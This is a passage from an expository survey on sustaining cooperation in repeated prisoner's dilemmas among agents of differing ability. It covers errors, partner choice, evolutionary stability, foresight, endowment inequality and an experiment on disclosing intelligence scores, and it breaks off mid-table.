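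Outside the laboratory, a partner can rarely see an agent's intentions and may have to rely on what the agent says about them. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let players announce their intended action in games with errors. Most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least occasionally. The messages raised cooperation when the benefits of cooperating were high and lowered it when those benefits were low. An agent's claim that it tried is therefore most useful when the agent already has a strong reason to cooperate.

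### When partners make their own mistakes

People may respond differently if a partner's errors are the partner's own. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) gave 214 people in Heidelberg a test of abstract reasoning and then had them play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. After each round there was a 75% chance of another. Some sessions separated people who scored above the median from those who scored below it, and others mixed them. Nobody was told how the groups had been formed. Ability here means skill at playing the game, so a less able player's cooperation was worth as much as anyone else's.

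Intelligence did not predict whether people cooperated at first, but it affected how they learned. Over the first 20 games, players in the high-scoring sessions cooperated about 10% more often than those in mixed sessions, and players in the low-scoring sessions cooperated about 22% less often. Lower-scoring players earned more in mixed sessions than among themselves, while higher-scoring players earned less. Average earnings were higher in the mixed sessions.

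In the mixed groups, higher-scoring players were less likely to return to cooperation after a partner's defection than when they played among themselves. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which less intelligent players make more mistakes carrying out their strategies. They attribute some mistakes to limited working memory, which makes players lose track of what their strategy requires, and others to inattention, which makes players choose the wrong action. In the model, players adopt harsher strategies as mistakes become more common, and the estimates from the experiment fit this prediction.

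Fudenberg and colleagues found the opposite response, leniency, when the computer made the errors. Proto and colleagues suggest that people may be lenient in this case because punishing a partner cannot reduce the computer's errors, though it might make a careless partner more careful. But the evidence comes from separate experiments that differ in more than the source of the errors, and they leave a systematic comparison to future research.

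If this explanation is right, people should punish lapses of attention more than limits of memory, which a partner cannot easily overcome. But players who see only a partner's moves can't tell the two apart. Harsher play also doesn't always encourage care. In the model, frequent mistakes lead players toward constant defection, which gives a less skilled partner no reason to improve.

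## What changes when agents can leave and find another partner?

A threat to stop helping works only on an agent that stays. Grim trigger deters defection in a permanent pair because a defector has no other partner to turn to. If agents can leave, a defector can take one round of help, leave, and start again with a stranger who doesn't know it defected.

In the running example, two high-ability agents with a δ of 0.5 each get a total of 6 by cooperating. If every new partner cooperates from the first round, an agent that defects and leaves every round gets 4 a round, for a total of 8. More patience doesn't help, because whatever δ is, a cooperator gets b − c a round and an agent that keeps defecting and leaving gets b.

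Cooperation can therefore last only if a new relationship is worth less than an established one. If V is the total value of starting again, an agent stays when

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b + δV.

For the two high-ability agents this means that V can be at most 4, although the relationship they already have is worth 6.

### Making a new start costly

*The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (Ghosh and Ray, 2023) compares several ways of lowering the value of a new relationship. New partners can exchange gifts that cost the giver more than they are worth to the recipient, such as lavish business dinners. In the running example, each agent would have to lose 2 this way at the start of every relationship. Partners can also be hard to find. Two high-ability agents can cooperate fully from the start if an agent without a partner has at most an even chance of finding one in each round. New partners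 can also begin cautiously, for instance by giving a third of the usual help in the first round and full help afterwards. A new relationship is then worth 1 + 3 = 4, which is just low enough.

Two new partners can safely skip a cautious start as long as everyone else keeps to it. A partner who defected would have to go through the cautious phase with someone else, so both have reason to cooperate, and by skipping that phase they get 6 instead of 4. But every new pair can reason this way, and once nobody starts cautiously, defectors lose nothing by leaving for a new partner.

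*Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (Ghosh and Ray, 1996) solves this problem by assuming that some agents are myopic, meaning they care only about the current round and always defect. Patient agents then have their own reasons to be careful with a stranger and to keep a patient partner, since another may be hard to find. Relationships begin with a test and move on to cooperation if both partners pass.

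Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the agents looking for partners are myopic and the rest are high-ability agents with a δ of 0.5, and that an agent can give any fraction of its full help at the same fraction of the cost. Strangers can then offer each other at most three quarters of full help in the first round. If they offered more, a patient agent would do better to defect and look for someone else.

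Ghosh and Ray prove in the later paper that an arrangement of this kind exists only if patient agents are scarce enough. In this example, they can make up at most about 71% of those looking for partners. Above that share, a good partner is so easy to replace that nobody has enough reason to keep one, so patient agents can cooperate only if there are enough agents who never cooperate.

Ghosh and Ray point to business practices that fit this account. Some lenders in Pakistan give new clients a small "testing loan". When political violence reduced the supply of roses in Kenya, exporters cut back on promised deliveries, but less for clients they had dealt with longer.

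In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson (1999) studies a single long-term partnership rather than a population that keeps forming new pairs. In his model, the partners jointly decide how much is at stake. He finds that the stakes generally start low and grow, and that good types can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

The running example suggests why. In permanent pairs at δ = 0.5, opening with full help was worthwhile only if at least a third of partners had high ability. Suppose instead that the first round takes place at a fraction s of full scale. The agent then loses only s with a low-ability partner, while finding a high-ability one is still worth 3 from the second round on. Opening is worthwhile if s is at most three times the share of high-ability partners. If only 10% of partners have high ability, an agent can open with up to 30% of full help.

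However, low stakes screen out only agents who defect immediately. An impatient agent may cooperate while little is at stake and defect later. An agent with a δ of 0.2 and a high-ability partner gains by waiting a round to defect if the stakes are about to rise by more than 25%. Raising the stakes more slowly removes this incentive to wait but postpones the benefits of full cooperation. Partners may also want to renegotiate the pace as they learn about each other. Watson (1999) shows in *Starting small and renegotiation* that a strong condition on renegotiation selects a unique equilibrium, in which the partners start small.

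### When the hidden trait is ability

In these models, agents care whether a partner will cooperate. Jung's (2007) working paper, *Preference-based Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, adapts Ghosh and Ray's model to agents who are equally patient but differ in ability. Other things being equal, cooperating with a high-ability partner yields a higher payoff than cooperating with a low-ability one.

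Agents without a partner form a large pool and meet at random. Each new pair plays a round in which both agents choose a level of cooperation between zero and some maximum. Each agent then sees the other's choice and decides whether to stay. If either wants to leave, both return to the pool, where nobody knows their past.

At first, each agent knows only its own type. If its partner gives any help, the agent can work out the partner's ability by comparing the partner's effort with the result.

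Let π_HH(a, a) be what a high-ability agent gets in a round when its partner also has high ability and both cooperate at level a. If it defects instead, it gets π_HH(0, a). Let x_H be the value to it of being back in the pool. Two high-ability agents who know each other's type can keep cooperating at level a only if

π_HH(a, a)/(1 − δ) ≥ π_HH(0, a) + δx_H.

The left side is the total from staying together, and the right side is the gain from one defection plus the discounted value of a new search. In a permanent pair, the last term would be zero and the condition would reduce to the earlier one for grim trigger. A similar condition applies to two low-ability agents. Jung assumes that partners choose the highest level of cooperation the condition allows, so no pair can gain by renegotiating.

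A high-ability agent leaves a low-ability partner once it discovers the partner's type, because it expects to find someone better. A low-ability agent can foresee this, so it expects to keep only another low-ability partner. This makes suitable partners scarce for both types, even though no agent is myopic. Because of the scarcity, a good match is worth keeping, and cooperation can extend to the whole population.

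Jung proves three propositions:

- An equilibrium of this kind exists if payoffs meet certain conditions and the difference in ability is wide enough.
- Agents cooperate less with a stranger than with a partner they know to be of their own type, unless cooperation with the known partner is already at the maximum. In that case, they may cooperate fully with strangers too.
- If agents are patient enough, partners of the same type cooperate at the maximum level as soon as they have identified each other.

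The last proposition applies only if an equilibrium exists, which patience alone does not guarantee. There may also be several equilibria, so Jung cannot say whether agents would be better off if more of the pool had high ability.

### How different can abilities be?

The ability gap must be wide enough that a high-ability agent prefers a new search to any terms a low-ability partner would accept. But a wide gap can also lead low-ability agents to betray one another. Jung notes that they may prefer to do so because the help high-ability agents give to strangers makes the pool more attractive to them.

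This happens in the running example when δ is 0.9 and half of the agents in the pool have high ability. At this δ, even two low-ability agents could cooperate in a permanent pair. High-ability agents do best by giving strangers full help. A low-ability agent that takes this help and leaves gets 4 from half of its partners on average, or 2 a round. It would get only 0.5 a round by staying with another low-ability agent. Low-ability agents therefore keep changing partners, and only high-ability agents form lasting pairs.

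High-ability pairs and low-ability pairs can both last if the less able agents are more productive. Suppose that help still costs 1 but is worth 10 from a high-ability agent and 9 from a low-ability one. This variant is also an illustration, not a published result. High-ability agents then give strangers full help, and low-ability agents give them about 64% of the help they could. After the first round, mixed pairs separate, while pairs of the same type stay together and cooperate fully.

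A low-ability agent can't keep a high-ability partner by giving full help and accepting less in return. The low-ability agent would do better to leave if it received less than about 90% of its partner's full help. But if it received 90%, the high-ability agent would get only 8.1 a round, less than the 8.6 it expects from searching for another partner.

If high-ability help is worth 10, this equilibrium exists only when low-ability help is worth between about 8.2 and 9.8. Below that range, two low-ability partners would each do better by defecting and returning to the pool. Above it, a high-ability agent can find terms that make a low-ability partner worth keeping, so the types do not separate. The range depends on the payoffs, but a wide gap in ability is not enough by itself to sustain this equilibrium.

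Jung also excludes cases in which betraying a high-ability partner brings a huge gain. This restriction is harmless in the donation game, where defecting saves c whoever the partner is. It matters more in joint ventures, where the most able partner may also be the most profitable to betray. In the running example at δ = 0.9, two high-ability agents in a permanent pair could cooperate fully even if a defector could seize up to 30 in one round. If they can leave, the limit falls to about 6.6.

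### Who gains from sorting

In the variant with help worth 10 and 9, all pairs could cooperate fully if they were permanent. An agent's average payoff per round, looking ahead from before it meets its first partner, would be:

| | Permanent random pairs | Pairs free to separate |
|---|---|---|
| High-ability agent | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| Low-ability agent | 8.5 | 7.9 |

High-ability agents gain a little from being able to leave, and low-ability agents lose much more. Sorting agents into pairs of similar ability doesn't raise total output here, because an agent's help is worth the same whoever receives it. Two mixed pairs produce as much as one high-ability pair and one low-ability pair. The overall loss comes from low-ability agents withholding help from strangers.

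In other kinds of work, sorting could raise total output if two able agents achieved more together than the sum of what each contributes to a weaker partner. It would waste more if an able agent's help were most useful to someone less able.

Agents in Jung's model cannot pay each other. If they could, a low-ability agent in the variant could keep a high-ability partner by paying it 0.8 a round. The partner would then get 8.8 instead of the 8.6 it expects from the pool, and the low-ability agent would get 8.2, which is also more than it expects from the pool. Accepting less help is a poor substitute because the low-ability agent gives up 10 for every 1 that its partner saves. So the loss of mixed pairs depends on whether partners can compensate each other, as it did when pairs were permanent.

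The freedom to leave helps more when agents are less patient. At δ = 0.5 in the original running example, only pairs of high-ability agents can cooperate once abilities are known. If agents can leave, a high-ability agent that meets a low-ability partner can look for another. Low-ability agents then have the same role as Ghosh and Ray's myopic agents, because their presence gives high-ability partners a reason to stay together.

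### How leaving affects the evolution of cooperation

Partner choice can support cooperation even when agents don't differ in ability. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) simulates populations that play the donation game and in which successful strategies spread. Everyone is equally able, and nobody learns anything about a new partner's past. In one set of simulations, pairs stay together until chance separates them. In the other, either partner can also leave after any round.

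When agents can leave, no population in which everyone cooperates from the first round is stable, because an agent could do better by defecting and then leaving for a new partner. Stable cooperation has to begin with at least one round of mutual defection. Even so, cooperation was on average 42% higher when agents could leave, across benefits from 1 to 6 times the cost and a wide range of probabilities that a pair would continue. Graser and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact figure, since it depends on the range they chose, but cooperation was at least as high with the option to leave at every point in that range.

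To explain the result, they compare two strategies that both defect in the first round and then cooperate. One responds to a later defection by defecting forever, and the other by leaving. When constant defectors are very rare, permanent punishment works better because it ties a defector to a partner who gives it nothing, whereas leaving frees the defector to exploit someone else. But as defectors become more common, the ones whose partners have left fill the pool of agents looking for a partner and mostly meet one another, while cooperators stay in their pairs. If cooperation is valuable enough and pairs last long enough, this sorting makes it harder for defectors to take over the population.

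Leaving also makes it easier for cooperation to start. In a population of constant defectors, an agent that defects and then leaves does no worse than the rest, so its strategy can spread by chance. Once it has spread, agents can do better by staying and, if their partner also stays, cooperating from then on. This route requires no minimum chance that the pair will continue.

In these simulations, agents stay with or leave a partner based on the partner's behavior, which evolution can change. When agents leave defectors, defection becomes less profitable and cooperative strategies spread. Leaving low-ability partners doesn't make them more able if ability is fixed, although it may affect how hard they try.

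### Choosing partners by their record

Agents often know something about a stranger before they choose. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) simulates groups of 100 agents, each of which can give up 1 unit of payoff so that a recipient gains 2. An agent has a good record if it helped at its last opportunity and a bad one if it refused. Agents cooperated 52% of the time when the program assigned recipients at random, and 96% of the time when they could search the group for a recipient with a good record.

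When a cooperative agent is randomly assigned to a defector, it either damages its own record by refusing to help or rewards defection by helping. An agent that can choose its partner avoids the defector. With partner choice, the average record of those who received help rose from −0.13 to 0.92, on a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good).

This remedy needs enough agents to choose from. Cooperation was still 95% in groups of 10, but it fell to 71% in groups of 4. Selection only partly favored choosiness. When Roberts let choosiness and willingness to give evolve together, about half of the agents were choosy, and cooperation averaged 88%.

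Roberts models single gifts rather than lasting partnerships. All gifts are worth the same, so an agent's record shows only whether it gave. Adding phenotypic defectors, which are agents that cannot give, reduced cooperation to 81%.

### Generosity as a display of ability

Agents can learn more from records if generous acts differ in size or difficulty. Some biologists explain conspicuous generosity as a display of ability. A hunter who regularly shares large amounts of meat shows that he can catch it, and this may bring him better partners.

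The running example shows when such a display would be credible. Suppose δ is 0.5, abilities are hidden, and high-ability agents accept only partners who have just made a public gift that lowers their own payoff. For a high-ability agent, the gift leads to a partnership worth 6 from the next round on, which discounts to 3 today. A low-ability agent can use the gift to get one round of help worth 4, which discounts to 2 today, before its partner leaves. A gift that lowers the giver's payoff by between 2 and 3 is therefore worthwhile only for high-ability agents.

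This works even though the gift costs both types the same, because a low-ability agent can't keep up the deception once the partnership begins. If the gift costs high-ability agents less, smaller gifts are enough. For example, if a gift costs a low-ability agent twice as much as a high-ability agent, any gift that costs the high-ability agent from 1 to 3 will separate the types.

The gift also gives a high-ability agent more reason to stay, because if it defects and leaves, it has to make another gift before it can find a good partner. Unlike a lavish business dinner, a gift of food or labor may be worth as much to the recipient as what the giver gives up, in which case nothing is wasted.

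A large gift is better evidence of ability than of willingness to help. An able agent may give generously because others are watching and then give its partner very little. Observers may learn more about an agent's willingness from the share of its resources that it gives away. Many participants in Raihani and Barclay's experiment preferred a poor but fair giver. An agent that relies on the size of its gifts to attract partners may therefore lose them to a less able agent that gives a larger share.

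## Can a population of mixed abilities stay cooperative?

Whether agents stay with a partner or look for another, the strategies that earn the most become more common, because people copy those who do well and animals with a successful strategy leave more offspring. So cooperation lasts only if no rival strategy can spread among cooperators.

Biologists use evolutionary stability, which Maynard Smith and Price introduced in 1973, to test whether a mixed population can stay cooperative. *Three Steps Ahead* (Heller, 2014) gives the definition. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if no alternative earns more against S than S earns against itself, and if any alternative that earns the same against S earns less against itself than S earns against it. A rare newcomer's share of the population then shrinks. If the newcomer does as well as S in both comparisons, selection does not remove it, and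 its share rises and falls by chance, which biologists call drift.

### How drift lets defectors in

Suppose that each agent plays ten rounds with one partner, and that helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives 4 to the recipient. (This example, like the earlier ones, is invented for illustration.) If everyone uses tit-for-tat, each agent earns 3 points a round, or 30 in all. An agent that cooperates unconditionally also earns 30, and nobody can tell it from the others, because it would behave differently only after a defection and nobody defects.

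Tit-for-tat therefore fails the second part of the definition, and unconditional cooperators can spread by drift. If tracking a partner's behavior lowers an agent's payoff by even 0.1 per pair, unconditional cooperators also spread by selection, because they earn 30 and conditional cooperators earn 29.9.

Defection becomes profitable as unconditional cooperators spread. A deliberate defector gets a payoff of 4 from a conditional cooperator, which stops helping after one round, but 40 from an unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 72% of the population, a defector earns more than any cooperator, and cooperation collapses.

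Biologists have disagreed about how serious this problem is. In *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, Bendor and Swistak (1995) contrast Axelrod and Hamilton's widely accepted conclusion that tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable with Boyd and Lorberbaum's claim that no pure strategy is. The conclusions differ partly because they rely on different definitions of stability. If using memory doesn't lower a player's payoff, no single rival strategy can earn more than tit-for-tat in a population that uses it. But two rivals arriving one after the other can still displace it.

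### Agents that cannot cooperate

Drift between conditional and unconditional cooperation depends on nobody defecting, because the two strategies then behave alike. But some individuals, called phenotypic defectors, are too young, ill or weak to help. The two strategies treat them differently, so selection can favour one over the other. Lotem, Fishman and Stone added phenotypic defectors to the theory of reciprocity in 1999. Fishman, Lotem and Stone, and separately Sherratt and Roberts, developed the argument in 2001.

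In the example, an unconditional cooperator with a partner that cannot help loses 1 in each of ten rounds. A conditional cooperator loses 1 in the first round and then stops, which saves it 9. If z is the share of the population that cannot cooperate, being conditional is worthwhile when

9z > 0.1,

which means z must be above about 1.1%.

Conditional cooperators also have to do better than deliberate defectors. If every agent that is able to cooperate does so conditionally, a conditional cooperator earns 30 from each able partner, loses 1 with each of the others, and pays 0.1 for keeping track. A deliberate defector gets 4 from each able partner and nothing from the rest. Conditional cooperators come out ahead when

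30(1 − z) − z − 0.1 > 4(1 − z),

which holds until z reaches about 96%. The table gives average earnings per pair for an able agent when all other able agents cooperate conditionally:

| Share that cannot cooperate | Unconditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator | Deliberate defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.00 | 29.90 | 4.00 |
| 5% | 28.00 | 28.35 | 3.80 |
| 50% | 10.00 | 14.40 | 2.00 |
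| 97% | −8.80 | −0.17 | 0.12 |

If deliberate defectors made up more than 1.1% of the population, they would give conditional cooperators the same advantage. But defectors earn so little among conditional cooperators that selection removes them, and drift then resumes. Selection among strategies does not remove youth or illness, which recur in every generation.

Frequent mutation may have a similar effect, because it keeps reintroducing strategies that selection would otherwise eliminate. When strategies remember only one round, high levels of cooperation normally evolve only if help is worth more than twice its cost. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that at intermediate mutation rates, high levels of cooperation evolve even when help is worth barely more than its cost. The paper attributes this to diversity, which makes defectors less stable and communities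 of cooperators more resilient.

Low ability does not stop drift the way inability does. If some agents' help is worth only 1.5 but they always give it, tit-for-tat players never meet a defection, and unconditional cooperators do just as well as they do. A mix of high-ability and low-ability agents who all cooperate is therefore no safer from drift than a population with equal abilities.

Phenotypic defectors do not help cooperation to start, either. When almost everyone defects, a conditional cooperator loses 1 in its first round with nearly every partner. In the example, conditional cooperators spread only if they make up more than about 4% of all possible partners. Whether the other 96% are unwilling or unable to help makes no difference, which is why the upper limit on z is also about 96%.

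### Errors, reputation and recovery

The example leaves out errors, which can greatly raise the required share of phenotypic defectors. Suppose that 1% of attempts to help fail by accident. When two agents both use tit-for-tat, one accident sets off a series of alternating retaliations, and their average earnings fall from 30 to 28.4. An unconditional cooperator with a tit-for-tat partner averages 29.3, because it ignores its partner's accidents and so prevents such a series. To offset this advantage, about 11% of the population would have to be unable to cooperate, compared with 1.1% in the example without errors.

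A more forgiving rule would reduce the losses from errors. But it would also waste more help on partners that cannot return it, so it would lose some of the advantage over unconditional cooperation that comes from avoiding such waste.

The example also leaves out reputation. If agents could recognize a phenotypic defector before the first round, conditional cooperators would no longer lose 1, and the required share would fall slightly, to 1%. But refusing to help such a partner could damage an agent's own reputation. In Roberts's simulations of reputation, phenotypic defectors still raised cooperation when partners met at random, though letting agents choose their partners raised it far more.

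Finally, the calculation ignores what happens to agents that cannot cooperate. Such an agent receives help worth 40 from an unconditional cooperator but only 4 from a conditional one. The population stays cooperative because its members stop helping partners who can't help back. This does not affect which strategy spreads as long as agents are equally likely to be incapable under every strategy, but it may matter a great deal to those who lose the help.

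Whether phenotypic defectors recover also matters. Suppose a partner cannot help in the first two rounds and then uses tit-for-tat for the remaining eight. An unconditional cooperator loses 2 while the partner is incapacitated and then earns 24, for a total of 22. A conditional cooperator stops helping after one round, the recovered partner copies its defection, and neither helps again, so it ends with −1. Unconditional cooperators thus do better than conditional cooperators by 23 with a temporarily incapacitated partner, and worse by only 9 with a permanently incapacitated one. So phenotypic defectors protect conditional cooperation only if their incapacity usually lasts as long as the relationship, or if conditional cooperators give partners a second chance.

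### Does past behavior reveal a type or an incentive?

Retaliation makes sense only if a partner that defected once is likely to defect again. André (2010), in *The Evolution of Reciprocity*, argues that most evolutionary models assume this. They allow only simple strategies, such as always defecting or copying the partner's last move, so an agent's past behavior reveals its fixed "social type" and therefore its future behavior.

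Without this restriction, a player learns little from a partner's defection. André's example is suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner. The best response to it is to overlook the first defection. With the payoffs used above, an unconditional cooperator earns 26 from such a partner, whereas a tit-for-tat player retaliates, falls into alternating defections and earns only 15. Unconditional cooperators therefore gain 11 over conditional ones in each such pair, but lose 9 in each pair with a phenotypic defector. If suspicious players make up 1% of the population, phenotypic defectors must make up at least 2.3%, instead of 1.1%, to stop unconditional cooperators from spreading.

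Phenotypic defectors fit the assumption of fixed types better than deliberate defectors do, because they cannot change their behavior at will. André doubts that everyone else's type is fixed enough. Brains exist to adapt behavior to circumstances, so he thinks it unlikely that people reciprocate merely because changing course is too hard. He points out that a promise to cooperate is less trustworthy than a record of cooperating, whereas the two should be about equally trustworthy if changing course were too hard.

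His alternative, which builds on work by Leimar, is that behavior reveals incentives. In the model, two players take turns choosing whether to help each other. At any time, exchange is worthwhile for a player if it gains more from receiving its partner's help than it loses by giving help. Each player knows only whether exchange is worthwhile for itself, and this usually stays the same for a while but can change during the relationship. André studies a strategy that copies the partner's last move when exchange is worthwhile and defects when it is not.

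This strategy avoids drift because its users sometimes defect. An unconditional cooperator therefore behaves differently from them, since it keeps helping partners who have stopped cooperating. A defection also indicates that the partner has probably entered a situation in which exchange is not worthwhile, and because situations persist, the partner will probably defect again. If situations never changed, many sequences of moves would not occur among users of the strategy, and selection would not act on their responses to those sequences.

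One such sequence still remains, in which a player keeps helping a partner that has lost interest. The player is supposed to defect at that point, so it must be following some other strategy. André rules out trouble from this sequence by requiring that the product of the two situations' costs be at least as large as the product of their benefits, and that changes of situation be rare enough during a relationship.

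The first condition prevents the two players from agreeing on an unequal exchange. Suppose that giving help lowers the interested player's payoff by 1 and receiving it adds 4. That player gains as long as it gets back more than one act of help for every four it gives. If the other player loses at least four times as much by giving help as it gains by receiving it, it can gain only if it receives more than four acts for each one it gives, so no rate of exchange benefits both.

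André counts skills and wealth among the lasting circumstances that shape people's incentives. On this view, ability affects behavior by changing what agents gain from cooperating with one another. The same is true in the running example, where a high-ability agent may refuse to help a low-ability partner but cooperate with an able one, whereas an inept agent will fail to help any partner. An observer can therefore often distinguish unwillingness from inability by checking whether an agent keeps defecting when its partner changes.

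André supports his account with findings from social psychology that personality explains only a moderate part of the variation in behavior. He also notes that colleagues reciprocate before they know much about each other's character. These observations count against simple types, but they do not test his model, and he acknowledges that choosing between the two explanations is largely an empirical matter. His strategy is only one of several possible equilibria, and he does not work out how often evolution would reach it.

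### Short-sighted and far-sighted agents

In Heller's model, players differ in foresight, which affects how well they play the game but not how much their help is worth. Pairs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length. A player with foresight k learns k rounds in advance when the game will end. Each player observes the other's foresight at the start with probability p. Each player gets A per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets A + 1 and the other gets 0.

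Heller shows that a population can settle into a mixture of players who look one step ahead and players who look three steps ahead, all of whom cooperate until the last few rounds. More foresight seems to be an advantage, because it lets a player defect just before its partner does. But evolution need not favor ever more of it until cooperation disappears, even if foresight doesn't directly reduce a player's payoff.

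A one-step player defects only in the last round. A three-step player normally defects in the last two, but it defects in the last three if it sees that its partner also looks three steps ahead. Being visibly short-sighted therefore has a benefit: a far-sighted partner that notices it will cooperate for one more round. Suppose that A = 4, p = 0.6 and foresight costs nothing. The next-to-last round and the one before it, which are the only rounds where the two kinds of player differ, then pay:

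| | Partner looks one step ahead | Partner looks three steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Player looks one step ahead | 8 | 4 |
| Player looks three steps ahead | 9 | 3.2 |

When most players are short-sighted, a far-sighted player earns more than they do by exploiting them. A short-sighted player earns more when most others are far-sighted, because it prolongs cooperation. The two kinds earn the same when about 44% of players are short-sighted.

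Heller proves that this mixture is stable if the expected length of the game is long enough and

A/(A − 1)² < p < (A − 1)/A.

This is the range when three-step foresight is free. A cost lowers the left-hand limit, and the cost must be below 1/A. The range widens as cooperation becomes more valuable:

| Payoff from mutual cooperation (A) | Probability of observing a partner's foresight |
|---|---|
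| 3 | No stable range |
| 4 | 44% to 75% |
| 6 | 24% to 83% |
| 10 | 12% to 90% |

If p is too low, far-sighted players seldom notice that a partner is short-sighted, so short-sightedness brings little benefit and becomes rare. A far-sighted player that cannot see its partner's foresight gains 1 immediately by defecting with three rounds left. But if the partner is short-sighted, the player loses A by defecting so early, because the partner would have cooperated for another round. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if more than 1/A of all players are short-sighted. When p is below its lower limit, too few short-sighted players remain, so players begin to defect earlier.

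If p is too high, players race to defect first. When a player with more than three steps of foresight sees that its partner looks three steps ahead, it gains 1 by defecting with four rounds left. Waiting a round gains it A, but only if the partner has not observed its foresight, which has probability 1 − p. It waits if (1 − p)A is more than 1, which gives the upper limit on p. Above that limit, players do better by defecting a round earlier, then another round earlier, and those with more foresight have the advantage.

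When A is above 3 and foresight reduces a player's payoff only slightly, Heller proves that this mixture is essentially the only stable population whose members cooperate early in the game as long as nobody has defected. Outside the range of p, no such population is stable. Partial knowledge of ability therefore supports cooperation better here than ignorance or full disclosure does. The most harmful discovery here is that a partner is highly able, whereas in the running example, about the value of a partner's help, the harm came from disclosing low ability.

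A population that always defects is also stable in Heller's model, though only barely when games are long. With A = 4 and a 99% chance of another round, reciprocators outperform the defectors once they make up about 0.33% of the population.

Players can undermine the mixture by lying about their foresight. Heller notes that if they could always pass for short-sighted without effort, everyone would defect in every round. He sketches a version in which it takes effort both to deceive and to detect deception. A similar mixture can then persist, with far-sighted players making the effort to look short-sighted.

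The model fits some features of human behavior. Heller cites an experiment by Selten and Stoecker with ten-round games, in which players usually cooperated for the first six rounds and began to defect only in the last four. This is evidence that players have limited foresight, but not evidence for Heller's explanation of it, because the experiment did not vary how well players could observe one another's foresight.

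### Groups whose inequality is known

When everyone's ability is known, cooperation can depend on how resources are divided. Players in Hauser and colleagues' public goods game may differ in both productivity and endowment, the amount each can contribute in a round.

Take the earlier pair, who have productivities of 1.9 and 1.3 and share the proceeds equally, and suppose that they have 1 unit between them in each round. If player i has endowment e and productivity r, and its partner has endowment e′ and productivity r′, grim trigger deters player i from keeping its endowment when

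δ × r′e′/2 ≥ e(1 − r/2).

The left side is what the player would lose next round if its partner stopped contributing. The right side is what it saves now by not contributing. For different divisions of the endowment, this gives:

| Share held by the more productive player | δ it needs | δ the less productive player needs | Can both contribute everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 3.32 | Never |
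| 30% | 0.03 | 0.86 | If δ is at least 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.37 | If δ is at least 0.37 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.16 | If δ is at least 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.04 | If δ is at least 0.69 |
| 95% | 1.46 | 0.02 | Never |

Giving the less productive player a smaller endowment reduces its temptation to keep the money and increases what it would lose if its partner stopped contributing. At δ = 0.3, the pair cannot cooperate fully with equal endowments, but it can if the more productive player holds between about 55% and 80% of the total. Very unequal endowments prevent full cooperation because the richer player would have to contribute a lot and would get too little back from its partner.

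Hauser and colleagues also find, in their general model, that extreme inequality prevents cooperation, but that some inequality of endowments may be necessary for it when players differ in productivity. They then ran an experiment that varied participants' endowments and productivities. Total earnings were highest when the more productive participants had the larger endowments, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive participants did.

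Both players can benefit from the unequal division. If they contribute everything, each receives 0.80 a round with equal endowments and 0.86 when the more productive player holds 70%, because that player then contributes more of the money. But choosing that division requires knowing who is more productive. If a group mistakenly gives 70% to the less productive player, the δ needed for cooperation rises from 0.18 to 0.86.

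## What do people do when they learn a partner's ability?

In the experiment by Hauser and colleagues, a partner's productivity determined how much their contributions were worth. In a prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs, however, a partner's reasoning ability does not change the value of their cooperation, so their score on a reasoning test matters only if it changes what a player expects them to do. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) tested whether people play differently when they see such scores in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*.

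### Showing players each other's test scores

One hundred people played the prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory in Heidelberg. Before playing, they had 30 minutes to solve 36 visual puzzles from the Raven test, a standard measure of abstract reasoning. The experimenters called it a "pattern game" and never mentioned intelligence.

Participants then played 26 repeated games, 92 rounds in all, and were randomly rematched after each game. In each round, both players got 48 units if they both cooperated and 25 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing.

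In three of the six sessions, with 52 participants, each player saw a line from 0 to 36. A dot marked the player's own score, and a short bar covered two possible scores, one of which was the partner's. The other 48 participants saw a blank space instead. Partners' scores always differed by at least one point, so every pair had a higher and a lower scorer.

Lambrecht and colleagues find that disclosure cut the odds of opening a game with cooperation by about 74%. That would lower a person's rate of opening with cooperation from 90% to about 70%, but only from 99% to 96%. The estimated average fall across all participants was 12 percentage points.

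The odds fell by almost 80% for the higher scorer in a pair, or 12.5 percentage points on average. The effect grew with the gap between the scores. The paper's coefficients imply that the higher scorer's odds fell by about 73% when the gap was 5 points and by about 90% when it was 10.

The estimated cut for lower scorers was 73%, with weaker statistical support (p < 0.1). Lambrecht and colleagues conclude that higher scorers became less cooperative, while the evidence on lower scorers is mixed. But the experiment does not establish that the two groups responded differently, because 73% is close to the 80% estimated for higher scorers and both estimates have wide margins of error.

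Lower scorers earned about 2.27 units less per opening round under disclosure, because they more often cooperated while their partner defected, which earned them 12 units. Higher scorers' opening earnings did not change detectably. Over the whole session, participants averaged 38.8 units a round with disclosure and 39.4 without it, a difference of about 15 euro cents per person. These averages may understate the harm, because participants in the disclosure sessions happened to score about two points higher on the test. The regressions adjust for this difference in scores.

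### Mixed evidence on strategies

Lambrecht and colleagues also estimate which strategies people used over whole games. For the first half of the session, they report these shares:

| Strategy | Higher scorers, scores hidden | Higher scorers, scores shown | Lower scorers, scores hidden | Lower scorers, scores shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10% | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Always defect | 13% | 14% | 25% | 17% |
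| Grim trigger | 34% | 28% | 25% | 35% |
| Tit-for-tat | 42% | 56% | 42% | 43% |

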